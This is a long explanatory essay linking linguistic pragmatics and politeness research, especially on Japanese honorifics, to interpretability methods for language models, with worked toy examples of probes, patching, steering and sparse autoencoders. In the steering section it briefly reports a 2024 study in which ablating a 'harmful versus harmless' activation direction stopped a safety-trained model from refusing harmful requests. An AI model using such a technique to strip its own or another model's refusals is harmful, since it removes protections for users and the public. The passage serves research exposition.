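# Can interpretability methods explain pragmatic and culturally situated meaning in language models?

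## What do linguists and anthropologists mean by meaning in context?

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies what people convey or do with an utterance in its context, beyond the literal meaning of the words. Linguistic anthropologists approach the same subject through social life, studying how ways of speaking mark people as friends, superiors, strangers or members of a group. Large language models now produce polite requests, hints and honorifics in many languages. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's outputs by examining the numbers it computes internally. Whether their methods can explain pragmatic meaning depends partly on what pragmatic meaning is, which scholars do not entirely agree on.

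A Japanese speaker who wants someone to open a window might say *mado o akete kurenai?* to a close friend, but would more likely say *mado o akete kudasaimasen ka?* to her professor. Both translate as "won't you open the window for me?", which is how Pizziconi (2003), in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, glosses the longer form. *Mado* means "window", *akete* is a form of "open", and the last verb in each request means "give", so the speaker is literally asking the hearer to give her the opening of the window. The longer version uses an honorific verb for "give" that elevates the giver, and adds an ending, *-mas-*, that marks formality towards the person addressed. If she swapped the two requests, the friend might wonder what had gone wrong between them, and the professor might take offence.

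### What a speaker conveys without saying it

The philosopher H. P. Grice gave pragmatics its best-known account of how listeners get from a speaker's words to the intended meaning. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagines someone asking how a mutual friend is doing in his new job at a bank. The answer is that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. With the last remark, the speaker says only that the friend has not been to prison, but suggests something else, perhaps that he is the sort of man to give in to temptation. Grice calls what a speaker suggests in this way an implicature.

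To explain how hearers recover implicatures, Grice proposes that people in conversation follow a cooperative principle, contributing what the accepted purpose of the talk requires at that point. Under this principle he lists four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (quantity), say what is true and supported by adequate evidence (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner).

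In an example from Davies (2000), A asks whether there is another pint of milk, and B replies that he is going to the supermarket in five minutes. This does not literally answer the question, but A assumes that B is cooperating and looks for something that would make the reply relevant. It would be relevant if the milk has run out and B means to buy some. B can expect A to reason this way and does nothing to stop it, so A concludes that this is what B meant. No word in the reply means that the milk is finished, and B could take the implication back without contradicting himself by adding that there is a pint behind the juice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes the same property, cancellation, with a speaker who adds that she does not mean to imply any doubt.

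Many implicatures arise when a speaker flouts a maxim, failing to fulfil it so openly that the hearer looks for a reason. Grice distinguishes flouting from quietly violating a maxim, which may mislead the hearer, and from opting out, as when a speaker says "my lips are sealed."

The speaker could also make the window request by implicature, saying only that the room is hot and leaving the professor to work out that she wants some air. The professor does not have to infer the respect in *kudasaimasen ka*, because the verb itself conveys it, and it would be odd for the speaker to add that she intended no respect. Grice recognised that conventional word meaning produces some implicatures. In his example, "he is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave", the word "therefore" signals that the bravery follows from the nationality, although the speaker has not strictly said so. Pizziconi notes that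 the linguist Stephen Levinson has treated honorifics as implicatures of this conventional kind. On politeness in general, Grice only mentions "Be polite" as a different sort of maxim, which may generate implicatures of its own. He stated his own maxims as if the purpose of talk were the efficient exchange of information, and he conceded that this was too narrow.

### What a speaker does by speaking

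In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin drew attention to uses of language that have little to do with information, such as promising, warning, apologising and requesting. He called the act performed in saying something its illocutionary force, and distinguished it from its effects, such as persuading or annoying the hearer. John Searle later developed the theory of speech acts and examined indirect ones, where the grammatical form suggests one act and the speaker performs another. "Could you close the door?" is a question in form, but the hearer usually responds by closing the door, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes.

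In Japanese, an opening phrase can change the speech act without changing the main clause. Pizziconi compares two sentences that share the words *mado o akete kudasai*, "please open the window". A speaker who begins with *sumimasen ga* ("excuse me, but") is making a request for her own benefit, while one who begins with *doozo* (roughly "do go ahead") is inviting the hearer to open the window if he likes. Pizziconi marks the longer request to the professor as unacceptable when it begins with *doozo*, because the speaker would be offering the hearer a benefit with that word while asking him for one in the rest of the sentence.

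Speakers can also use a single expression to do several things. *Revisiting the binary view of honorifics in politeness research* (Kádár, House and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 uses of *otsukare* and its variants, a Japanese expression that acknowledges someone's hard work. In 24 cases, speakers were only thanking someone. In 35 they were also greeting the person, in 20 taking leave, and in 16 congratulating. In the remaining five they were expressing sympathy without thanks. A dictionary entry of "thank you" would give the expression's core meaning but miss most of what speakers used it to do.

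### Politeness as a calculation, and the Japanese objection

Speech act theory explains how both window requests count as requests, but not why the speaker needs both. The most influential answer, in Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), starts from face, the public self-image that members of any community want to maintain. Positive face is the desire for approval and appreciation, and negative face is the desire to act freely and not be imposed on. Many everyday acts threaten one or the other. Asking someone to open a window intrudes slightly on her freedom, and criticising her essay threatens her wish for approval. In this theory, politeness is how speakers soften such face-threatening acts.

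The speaker can ask baldly ("open the window"). She can use positive politeness, which shows liking or common ground ("you're nearest, be an angel and get the window"). She can use negative politeness, which hedges, apologises and leaves room for refusal ("I'm sorry to trouble you, but could you possibly..."). She can hint, or put up with the heat. Brown and Levinson tie the choice to the weight of the act:

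W = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R

D is the social distance between speaker S and hearer H, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the act counts as in a given culture. Invented numbers on a scale from 1 to 7 illustrate how the sum works.

| Request | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a sister to open the window | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Asking a new professor to open the window | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
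| Asking a sister for a lift to the airport at four in the morning | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

The theory predicts that speakers soften heavier acts more, so they should take more care with the professor than with the sister at the window. The second and third requests have the same weight, but a Japanese speaker would probably phrase them differently. The speaker uses honorifics with the professor even for a tiny favour, but is more likely to apologise to the sister and plead with her in plain speech. Full honorifics might strike her as a joke. Adding the three factors together hides which one made the total large.

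Yoshiko Matsumoto criticized the theory on this point in the late 1980s, using the sentence "Today is Saturday". In Japanese, this can be *kyoo wa doyoobi da*, *kyoo wa doyoobi desu* or *kyoo wa doyoobi degozaimasu*, in rising order of politeness. Stating the day of the week threatens nobody's face, but the speaker must still choose a form, and the choice depends on whom she is talking to. Matsumoto concluded that speakers use Japanese honorifics to acknowledge a relationship, not to repair a threat to face. She also held that Japanese speakers care chiefly about their position in a group and their acceptance by it, and that the wish to protect one's own territory is alien to them.

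Sachiko Ide made a related argument in 1989 with the term *wakimae*, usually translated as discernment. A speaker using discernment chooses the form that social norms prescribe for the ranks and roles of the people present. Ide contrasted this with volition, the strategic politeness that Brown and Levinson describe, and thought discernment was more prominent in Japanese. In *Roots of the wakimae aspect of linguistic politeness*, she connects *wakimae* to the many Japanese forms that show a speaker's attitude to the context, and to a sense of self that separates an in-group (*uchi*) from an out-group (*soto*).

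Two defenders of Brown and Levinson, Mayumi Usami and Atsushi Fukada, answered with the formula. When the hearer is a superior, P rises and raises W, so the speaker uses a politer form. This works well for the window example but not for the Saturday one. Pizziconi, who sides with Brown and Levinson on much else, objects that neither defender explains what there is to soften in a remark about the day of the week. Haugh (2005), in *The importance of "place" in Japanese politeness*, rejects the reply on the same ground.

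Pizziconi's own defence is more careful and addresses Matsumoto's other main example. On first meeting, Japanese speakers say *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, literally something like "please treat me favourably". Matsumoto read this as an imposition that nonetheless shows deference, which Brown and Levinson's theory should rule out. Pizziconi replies that the humble construction in the formula normally describes acts that benefit the other person. A student can use it to offer to write down her classmates' email addresses for the teacher, but it sounds wrong if she offers to write an essay. *Doozo* is also used in offers, invitations and begging. She argues that the formula therefore honours the hearer as someone with favours to give, which makes it positive politeness. She adds that Japanese speakers do respect each other's territory, for instance by softening "you are too excited" into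 "might it not be that you are too excited?"

Haugh accepts that the picture is complicated, but doubts that either kind of face explains the formula. He proposes that Japanese politeness depends on place, meaning both the group one belongs to and where one stands relative to others. For example, a secretary who takes a call from outside the company speaks of his own boss in humble forms. The boss keeps his rank, but during the call he belongs to the secretary's side, and the secretary is being modest about that side as a whole.

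Matsumoto's Saturday sentences are strong evidence against the weight formula as a theory of honorifics, but much weaker evidence that Japanese speakers have no concern for territory. The opposing view, that speakers simply obey norms, also has problems. Haugh cites Shigeko Okamoto's finding that actual usage often departs from the prescribed forms, and Kádár and colleagues list several critics since 2000 who argue that discernment fails to capture how politeness works in Japanese and Korean. Pizziconi raises a problem for both sides. It can be very hard to tell whether a speaker is following a norm or expressing an intention in a given utterance, since the speaker may well intend to be seen as someone who follows norms.

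### Deference without politeness, and without agreement

Deference is the display of respect for another person's standing. In his 1956 essay on deference and demeanour, Erving Goffman describes it as a way of showing appreciation of the recipient, through bows and titles as much as through sentences. Brown and Levinson classify it as one of several negative politeness strategies. Matsumoto ties it to rank, at least in Japan.

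Politeness is broader than deference. Haugh describes two people who have just met, one of whom switches to a more casual style while making a joke. This shows less deference, but it can come across as polite because it briefly puts them in the same group. People can also use honorifics without being polite. Kádár and colleagues allow for ironic uses, and their Japanese informants avoided *gokurou*, an honorific for thanking someone for hard work, because it sounds bossy.

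What a speaker accepts as true can also vary independently of how she treats the other person's standing, even if the two tend to go together in many workplaces. The student who asks for the window in the most respectful Japanese can tell the professor, just as respectfully, that he has the date of a poem wrong. Her friend can say "yeah, true" in the plainest speech and agree with every word.

### Pointing to a context

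The reference of words like "I", "here" and "now" depends on who says them, where and when. David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (written in 1977 and published in 1989) gave the standard account of these words, which separates two levels of meaning, character and content. An expression's character is the rule that speakers learn, such as that "I" refers to whoever is speaking and "here" to the place of speaking. Given a context, the character yields a content, which for a sentence is the claim it makes about the world, and this claim can be true or false. Formally, a character is a function from contexts to contents, and a sentence's content is a function from circumstances (ways the world might be) to truth values.

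If Ana in Lisbon and Ben in Oslo both say "I am here", the character is the same, but Ana expresses the content that she is in Lisbon and Ben that he is in Oslo. If Ana says "I am late" and Ben tells her "you are late", they both express the content that Ana is late, using sentences with different characters.

The window request contains an indexical of this sort. Both verbs for giving imply that the favour comes to the speaker or to her side, so the beneficiary changes with whoever is talking. Kaplan's two levels can account for that change. But if the same speaker addresses the same hearer, the plain and honorific versions pick out the same favour from the same person, so the difference that would matter to the professor is not part of the content.

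Understanding even a word like "here" may require knowing more than who is speaking and where. *Referential Practice*, Hanks's study of Maya, links words for person and place to body space, the layout of the home, and agricultural and ritual practice. A learner who assumed that the Maya words only pick out a person or a location would miss some of what they refer to.

Michael Silverstein's *Shifters, linguistic categories, and cultural description* (1976) widened the idea much further. It took up Charles Sanders Peirce's notion of an index, a sign connected to its object by some real link, as smoke is to fire. "I" and "here" are referential indexes because they pick out something the sentence is about. The *-mas-* ending in the request to the professor is a social (or nonreferential) index because it points to a relation between the people talking, which the sentence is not about.

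Silverstein also distinguished indexes that presuppose a context from indexes that help to create one. "This table" fails unless there is a table the hearer can identify. An honorific between a student and a professor who have known each other for years mostly presupposes their relationship. But if two colleagues have always spoken formally to each other and one of them says the casual *akete kurenai?*, the speaker is proposing a closer relationship, and whether it is established depends on the reply. Silverstein saw the distinction as a matter of degree, and most social indexes do some of both. He also warned that the effect rarely comes from one form alone. Earlier forms of address, posture and the rest of the sentence contribute, but speakers tend to notice only the most obvious part.

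### How forms acquire social meanings

Later, in work on what he called indexical order, Silverstein described how new social meanings build on existing ones. A form first points to some feature of the situation, such as the standing of the person addressed. People then develop ideas about the kind of speaker who uses it, and the form comes to point to those qualities as well. An honorific first used to show respect for the hearer may end up marking the speaker as refined or old-fashioned. Pizziconi reports an example from Ide's work, in which some Japanese speakers put the honorific prefix *o-* on words for their own things, such as *o-heya* for their own room. They can hardly be deferring to themselves, and Ide thinks they want to show that they command a polished way of speaking.

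A register is a way of speaking that people associate with a kind of situation, relation or speaker. Examples include formal Japanese and the vocabulary of wine tasting in American English, which Silverstein (2004), in *"Cultural" Concepts and the Language-Culture Nexus*, calls "wine-talk". Wine-talk describes the wine and also presents the speaker as someone who knows about wine. Silverstein argues more generally that talk brings cultural concepts into play without anyone stating them. He discusses a filmed conversation from about 1974 in which a law student repeatedly asks a social work student where he "came from" before. The question makes sense only because both men share assumptions about which earlier places and stages of life count. Someone who knows those assumptions hears two students getting acquainted, and may also hear a game of one-upmanship.

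People also comment on language use, as when they call a remark rude, tell a child not to use that tone, or classify an expression as *keigo*, the Japanese term for respectful language. Linguistic anthropologists use the term metapragmatics for language or signs that describe or frame language use. Metapragmatics matters because a social index alone does not fully determine what is meant. The same honorific can convey respect, coldness or mockery, and people interpret it partly through shared ideas about what such forms are for. Some scholars go further and hold that participants make the meaning jointly as they interact.

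A community's shared ideas about a linguistic form can be poor descriptions of how people use it. Pizziconi (2011), in *Honorifics*, treats variation in use and interpretation as normal and investigates why stereotyped, "typical" meanings exist at all. A Japanese speaker who says that honorifics show respect is reporting something real about how her community understands them, even if she has used one to snub a neighbour.

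### Knowing a language and knowing how to use it

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, from performance, her actual use of it, including slips and distractions. He took linguistic theory to be about an ideal speaker in a completely uniform community. On that approach, someone who can form and understand both window requests has the relevant competence, whichever one she says to the professor.

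Dell Hymes, an anthropologist and linguist, replied that a person who knew only grammar would be a social misfit. A child who learns a language also learns when to speak, what to talk about with whom, and in what manner. Hymes called this broader ability communicative competence, and in 1972 he proposed four questions to ask about any utterance: whether the grammar allows it, whether people can process it given limits such as memory, whether it is appropriate to the context, and whether anyone actually says it. Chomsky later recognized a pragmatic competence alongside the grammatical one, so the two positions are closer than simple summaries suggest.

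Both window requests are grammatical and easy to process, which answers Hymes's first two questions. His third question is whether a request is appropriate, and that depends on who is sitting by the window. His fourth, whether people actually say such a thing, is easy to overlook because a sentence can be grammatical, easy to process and courteous and still be one that no speaker of Japanese would think of saying.

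## What do interpretability methods measure, and what would count as success?

Developers begin training a large language model by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. This task comes close to Hymes's fourth question, whether people actually say a thing. A model that predicts well will have learned that few people write a bare "open the window" to a professor. But its predictions alone do not show whether it has anything like a general distinction between polite and blunt requests, or only a large stock of phrases that tend to occur together. To find out, researchers record the numbers inside the model and change some of them.

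In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) note that researchers use "mechanistic interpretability" loosely for any study of a model's internals, and strictly for work that identifies causal steps between input and output. Someone who asks why a model replied courteously usually wants to know those causal steps, but several common methods describe the model's internals without identifying them.

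Suppose two people give a model the same letter. One writes "Could you please summarise this letter?" and the other writes "Summarise this letter." The model begins its first reply with "Certainly" and its second with "Here". Invented numbers for this pair can illustrate what each method returns.

### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out a normalisation step, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the whole layer as two additions:

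h_mid = h_l + Attention(h_l)

h_(l+1) = h_mid + FeedForward(h_mid)

Here h_l is the activation entering layer l, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at the final position by a matrix, W_U, to give every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

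Information travels only forwards through the text, so the activation at "Could" cannot reflect the later word "please". Researchers who want to study how the model represents a whole request therefore often look at the last position before the reply.

Many methods also rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a property such as positive sentiment corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If politeness has such a direction, the activation for the first request should lie further along it than the activation for the second.

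### Probes

To build a probe for politeness, a researcher collects, say, a thousand polite and a thousand blunt requests, runs the model on each, and records the activation h at the same layer and position. She then fits a simple classifier:

P(polite) = σ(w · h + b)

The vector w has one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Finally, she tests the classifier on requests that were not used to train it. For the two requests about the letter, it might return 0.97 and 0.04.

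If the probe is accurate on new requests, something in the activations correlates with the label, but it may be trivial. If every polite request in her data ends in a question mark, the probe could just be detecting question marks, and it would then class "What's taking you so long?" as polite. She can guard against this by including polite requests that end in a full stop and rude questions.

A probe can also learn the task from its training data even if the model has not organised the information in any useful way. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that, in poorly designed experiments, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to address this problem. These tasks give each word a fixed, arbitrary label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. To check a probe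 for politeness in requests, a researcher might give "summarise", "translate" and every other verb a random label of 0 or 1. If the probe scores 95% on politeness and 92% on the random labels, the researcher learns little about the model from the first score. The 95% would be much more informative if the control score were 55%.

Control tasks do not show whether the model uses the information. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) stresses that an accurate probe shows a correlation between activations and labels, not that the model uses the encoded information to make predictions. One follow-up is to erase the direction w from the activations and see whether the outputs change. If the model still begins its reply to the polite request with "Certainly", that opening probably did not depend on what the probe found.

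### Input attribution

An attribution method starts from an output and works back to the input. In a common version, the score of token i is

score_i = ∇_i f · x_i

where x_i is the vector for token i, f is the output quantity to explain, and ∇_i f is the gradient, which measures how much f would change if each number in x_i changed very slightly.

If f is the logit of "Certainly", the scores mix several reasons the model produces that word, including that it can begin an English sentence. Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig therefore proposed in 2022 that researchers explain why a model produces one token instead of another. For the running example, f becomes the logit of "Certainly" minus the logit of "Here", and the method might return 1.6 for "please", 0.9 for "Could", 0.4 for the question mark, and close to zero for the rest.

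Attribution scores are useful, and they can show how much each part of a sentence contributed to the model's output, including parts that speakers rarely notice. But they don't show how the model interpreted "please". The scores could be the same whether the model answered "Certainly" because it registered courtesy, because it registered formality, or only because "Certainly" often follows "please" in its training text.

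The scores also have technical faults. A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to the input, so it can be near zero for a word whose removal would alter the reply. A variant, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, but Ferrando and colleagues cite a proof that popular methods, including this one, do not reliably predict what a model would do if its input were different. A researcher can check by deleting a word and running the model again. Deleting "please" leaves a grammatical sentence, but deleting "Could" leaves the odd string "you please summarise this letter?", and the model's response to that may have little to do with how it handles ordinary requests.

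Researchers can also attribute an output to components inside the model. Each attention head and feed-forward network adds its output to the residual stream, so the final logits are, apart from normalisation, a sum of their contributions. To measure how much one component directly favoured "Certainly" over "Here", researchers multiply its output by the W_U column for each word and subtract the second result from the first. This difference leaves out any influence the component had through later layers.

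### Activation patching

Activation patching tests a causal claim. The researcher runs the model on the polite request and stores its activations. Then she runs it on the blunt request, but at one layer and position she replaces the activation with the stored one and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Her measure is

effect = D(blunt, with h replaced by h_polite) − D(blunt)

where D is the logit of "Certainly" minus the logit of "Here". Suppose D is +3 for the polite request and −2 for the blunt one, and that the patched run gives +2. The patch has moved D by 4 points out of a possible 5, or 80% of the gap. Repeating this at every layer and position gives a map of where the difference between the two requests is carried. It might sit at the word "please" in the early layers and at the end of the request later on.

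She can also do the reverse, putting the blunt activation into the polite run. The original experiment tests whether the polite activation is enough to produce the courteous opening, and the reverse tests whether the opening depends on that activation.

Either way, the patch carries across everything that differs between the two requests at that point, including sentence length and the question mark. A narrower version changes only the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction u, a vector of length 1:

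h_new = h_blunt + ((h_polite − h_blunt) · u) u

If u comes from the politeness probe and this smaller patch still produces "Certainly", the evidence that the model uses that direction is considerably stronger, though still not conclusive. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, repeats a warning about an "interpretability illusion", in which a patch activates a dormant pathway that plays no part in the model's normal processing. Patching can also make a part that normally matters look unimportant, because later components sometimes compensate for the patch. Some researchers replace activations with zeros or random noise instead of values from another request, which can push the model into states it would never enter on real text.

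### Difference of means and steering

A researcher can find a candidate direction without training a classifier. She averages the activations for the polite requests, averages those for the blunt ones, and subtracts:

v = mean(h_polite) − mean(h_blunt)

If activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for polite and (1, 2) for blunt requests, v would be (2, −1). To steer the model, she adds a multiple of v while it runs:

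h_new = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. With α = 1, a blunt request whose activation is (1.2, 1.9) moves to (3.2, 0.9), well inside the polite region. Subtracting v should have the reverse effect, and she can also remove the direction. Ferrando and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which Andy Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from that for harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction from a model trained for safety stopped it from refusing harmful requests.

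If adding v makes the model answer "Summarise this letter" with "Certainly", then v affects how the model replies, but it may not represent the user's politeness, which the researcher set out to study. Because v is a difference of means, it contains whatever separates the two groups of requests on average, so it might represent questions as opposed to commands, or long sentences as opposed to short ones. Adding v might also raise the logit of "Certainly" directly, whatever the user had written. Or it might make the model's own writing more formal without changing how the model interprets the request, in which case v would represent the politeness of the speaker the model is imitating.

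She can separate some of these possibilities by changing the task. If v represents the user's courtesy, adding it should also affect the model's answer when she asks whether the user was polite. She should also check that the summary stays accurate and fluent. Steering works better on some inputs than on others, so a few successful examples are weak evidence.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and difference-of-means vectors find only what researchers have thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples of a property such as politeness. Researchers use sparse autoencoders because individual neurons in a feed-forward network often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

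The autoencoder is a small network that researchers train separately on activations from the finished model. It has an encoder and a decoder:

a = ReLU(W_enc (h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers, a. ReLU sets every negative value to zero, so no feature can be active by a negative amount. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, which are the columns of W_dec. Each column is a feature, and the matching number in a states how active the feature is. The two b terms are constants that the network learns. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

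loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in a)

The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, favours using few features at a time. Suppose one solution has a reconstruction error of 1 and activities that add up to 4, and another has an error of 0.5 and activities that add up to 12. With λ at 0.1, the losses are 1.4 and 1.7, so the sparser solution has the lower loss. With λ at 0.01, they are 1.04 and 0.62, so the denser one does. The features found therefore depend partly on the researchers' choice of λ, as well as on the model.

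To find features relevant to politeness, a researcher runs many polite and blunt requests through the model and the autoencoder and looks for the features whose activity differs most between the two groups. For the request with "please", she might find one feature with an activation of 6.2 that is inactive for the blunt request, and another that is active for any question. She then reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and gives the feature a short label, often with a language model's help.

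Autoencoders are good for finding candidate features that nobody had thought to test, but Saphra and Wiegreffe say they inherit many of the criticisms of probing, including the lack of causal grounding. A researcher still has to switch a feature off or turn it up and see what the model does. Autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly, and Ferrando and colleagues report one finding that the part an autoencoder fails to reconstruct changes the model's predictions much more than random noise does. That part could contain information important to pragmatic meaning, which a researcher who looked only at the features would miss.

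### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs combine features with attribution. The researcher runs the model on one input, finds which features are active at each layer and position, and estimates how much each contributed to later ones. In a simple form, the link from feature s to feature t has the strength

link(s → t) = a_s × ∂a_t / ∂a_s

which is the activity of s multiplied by how sensitive t is to small changes in s. Researchers usually keep the attention patterns fixed for this calculation, which makes the attention step linear and so easier to split into paths. They then discard weak links and draw the rest as a diagram.

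The graph for the polite request might run from "please" and "Could" to a feature for courteous requests, then to a feature for obliging replies, and then to "Certainly". A second path might run from the question mark to "Certainly" through a feature for questions that invite a yes. In the graph for the blunt request, both paths would be missing or weak.

Of these methods, attribution graphs come closest to what people ordinarily mean by explaining an output, because they propose intermediate steps. They are also the easiest to over-interpret. Researchers label the features, and the links between them are approximations for a single input, so an arrow from "courteous request" to "obliging reply" can look more like an account of politeness than it is. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to particular words. A researcher can test a proposed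 path by suppressing the courteous-request feature and checking whether the obliging-reply feature weakens and "Certainly" then becomes less likely.

### What the methods of 2026 add

The logit lens, a simple technique from 2020, applies W_U to an activation from the middle of the model, as if the remaining layers did not exist, and lists the highest-scoring words. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a refinement called the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It takes account of what the remaining layers typically do:

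J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

readout(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h))

The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at layer l and position t would affect the final activation at the same or a later position t′. The average is over positions and a thousand varied prompts, and "norm" is the model's usual normalisation. The result is a ranked list of words the activation would tend to make the model produce at some point, whether or not it produces them this time. For the polite request, the list might include "polite" or "request" as well as words about letters.

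Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to study Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read the same passages under two instructions. One was to predict the next word, which required sensitivity to a property such as the passage's dialect, register or tense. The other was to name that property. For a passage about past events, the word "past" appeared in the readout when the model was asked when the events took place, but never when it only had to continue the text. Its continuations respected the relevant property in every case. A model could likewise reply in a suitably formal register without the word "formal" appearing anywhere in the readout.

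In a second experiment, the word was present but some tasks did not depend on it. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" inside the model. When asked what language the passage was in, the model now answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to such questions almost every time but left the continuations largely unchanged.

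Asking a model whether a request is polite elicits a metapragmatic judgement, and the representation behind that judgement may differ from the one that shapes the model's reply to the request. A researcher who finds that a model uses a direction therefore has to say what the model uses it for, such as judging politeness or producing a reply.

Results in the same paper also suggest that most of a difference-of-means vector may have little to do with the model's ability to name the concept the vector appears to represent. The researchers computed these vectors for a range of concepts and split each one into a part that the lens could express in a few words and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. When the model had to name something it was thinking of, swapping the first part put the substitute concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials,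 compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

The lens has limits as a tool for pragmatics. It can only return single tokens, so it may return "polite" but not "modest about one's own side". The tokens are also unordered. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how these ideas are related. The secretary who speaks humbly of his own boss to an outside caller is a harder case, since "humble", "boss" and "caller" would not show who is being modest about whom. The lens also works poorly in early layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, puts the informative range at roughly 38 to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

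Outside Anthropic, a mathematical analysis by Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, concluded that a readout is an expectation about the model's coming outputs, mostly over a short horizon. If so, "polite" in a readout might reflect the tone of the answer the model is about to give more than its reading of the user. The Jacobian lens's gain over the older logit lens can also be small. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the two on the model Minerva-7B, looking for words that the model represents internally but suppresses in its output. In the middle-to-late layers, the Jacobian lens found such words for 25 prompts and the logit lens for 21.

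Other recent methods describe an activation in whole sentences. One approach trains a second network to describe the activation in enough detail that a third can reconstruct it from the description. Sentences suit pragmatic meaning better because they can state who is deferring to whom. But these methods require much more computation, and Gurnee and colleagues caution that the descriptions may include information that is not in the activation.

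### Five tests for a claimed representation

No single result from these methods would show that a model represents politeness. The 2026 survey of language abilities makes the same point about a much simpler phenomenon, subject-verb agreement in "the keys are". A model's preference for "are" over "is" could reflect how common the phrase is. A strong claim also needs evidence that particular activations carry the subject's number to the verb, that they do so with new words and sentence structures, and that frequency does not explain the result. For pragmatic meaning, these requirements can be turned into five tests.

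| Test | What a researcher has to show | How a claim about politeness could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A simple classifier recovers the distinction from activations on new examples and clearly beats a control task | The probe does almost as well on arbitrary labels |
| Causally used | Changing the representation changes a stated behaviour in the predicted way | The model's replies stay the same after the direction is erased |
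| Specific | The representation tracks this property and not its usual companions | Steering makes replies longer and more formal, and no more courteous |
| General across contexts | The result holds for new wordings, topics and relationships, and for other languages if the claim covers them | The feature responds to "please" but not to a considerate hint |
| Matched to a distinction speakers recognise | The model's categories line up with contrasts that matter to people who use the language | The feature treats a respectful honorific and a mocking one alike |

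Probes can test decodability, and patching and steering can test causal use. The other two of the first four tests, specificity and generality, depend less on the method than on the examples. A researcher with only the two requests about the letter cannot tell whether she is measuring politeness or question form, however sophisticated her tools are. She also needs a blunt question, a polite command and a courteous request without "please", in conversations between strangers as well as friends.

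The fifth test requires evidence from outside the model. Researchers can settle most cases of subject–verb agreement with a grammar book, but the standard for politeness is what speakers treat as polite, so the first thing to check is whether their labels reflect that. For example, Japanese speakers distinguish all three of Matsumoto's ways of saying "Today is Saturday." A feature that separated the plainest form from the other two but did not distinguish those two from each other would capture only part of the distinction, even if it passed every other test. Asking speakers for definitions is not enough, because their descriptions can be far from their usage. How they respond to a form, and which form they choose for whom, is better evidence.

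A representation can pass some of these tests and fail others, and the pattern of failures is often informative. Suppose a feature responds only to the word "please". It would be decodable, could be highly specific to that word, and might well help the model produce "Certainly". But it would not respond when a speaker asks for the window to be opened by remarking that the room is hot, and it would respond just as strongly to "Will you please be quiet?"

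## Can politeness and formality be found inside a model?

In 2016, Malika Aubakirova and Mohit Bansal trained a small neural network to label written requests as polite or impolite. They used saliency, an early gradient-based form of input attribution, to find out which words pushed the label toward polite or impolite. Many of these words were markers that politeness theorists had already described, and others pointed to strategies missing from an older classifier built on a hand-made list. When Aubakirova and Bansal added the new strategies to that list, the older classifier's accuracy moved closer to the network's. This was a good check on the method because it showed that the cues were useful outside the network in which they were found.

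Their network was trained only to reproduce people's politeness labels, so it almost had to contain something that tracked those labels, whereas a language model trained to predict text doesn't have to.

### A feature for talk about manners

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features of several models, lists a GPT-2 feature labeled "terms related to rudeness and politeness". GPT-2 is a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The feature activates most strongly on the word "rude", at 32.6. Its strongest activation on "polite" is 26.4, in a sentence warning someone to remain polite or leave. The other listed texts mention rude restaurant staff, politely declined offers and disrespectful remarks.

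Nearly all of the feature's strong activations are on words that name good or bad manners, and none are on polite wording such as "could you possibly". The feature detects metapragmatic vocabulary. It would probably be active for "Open the window, and don't be rude about it" and inactive for "Would it be a nuisance to open the window?"

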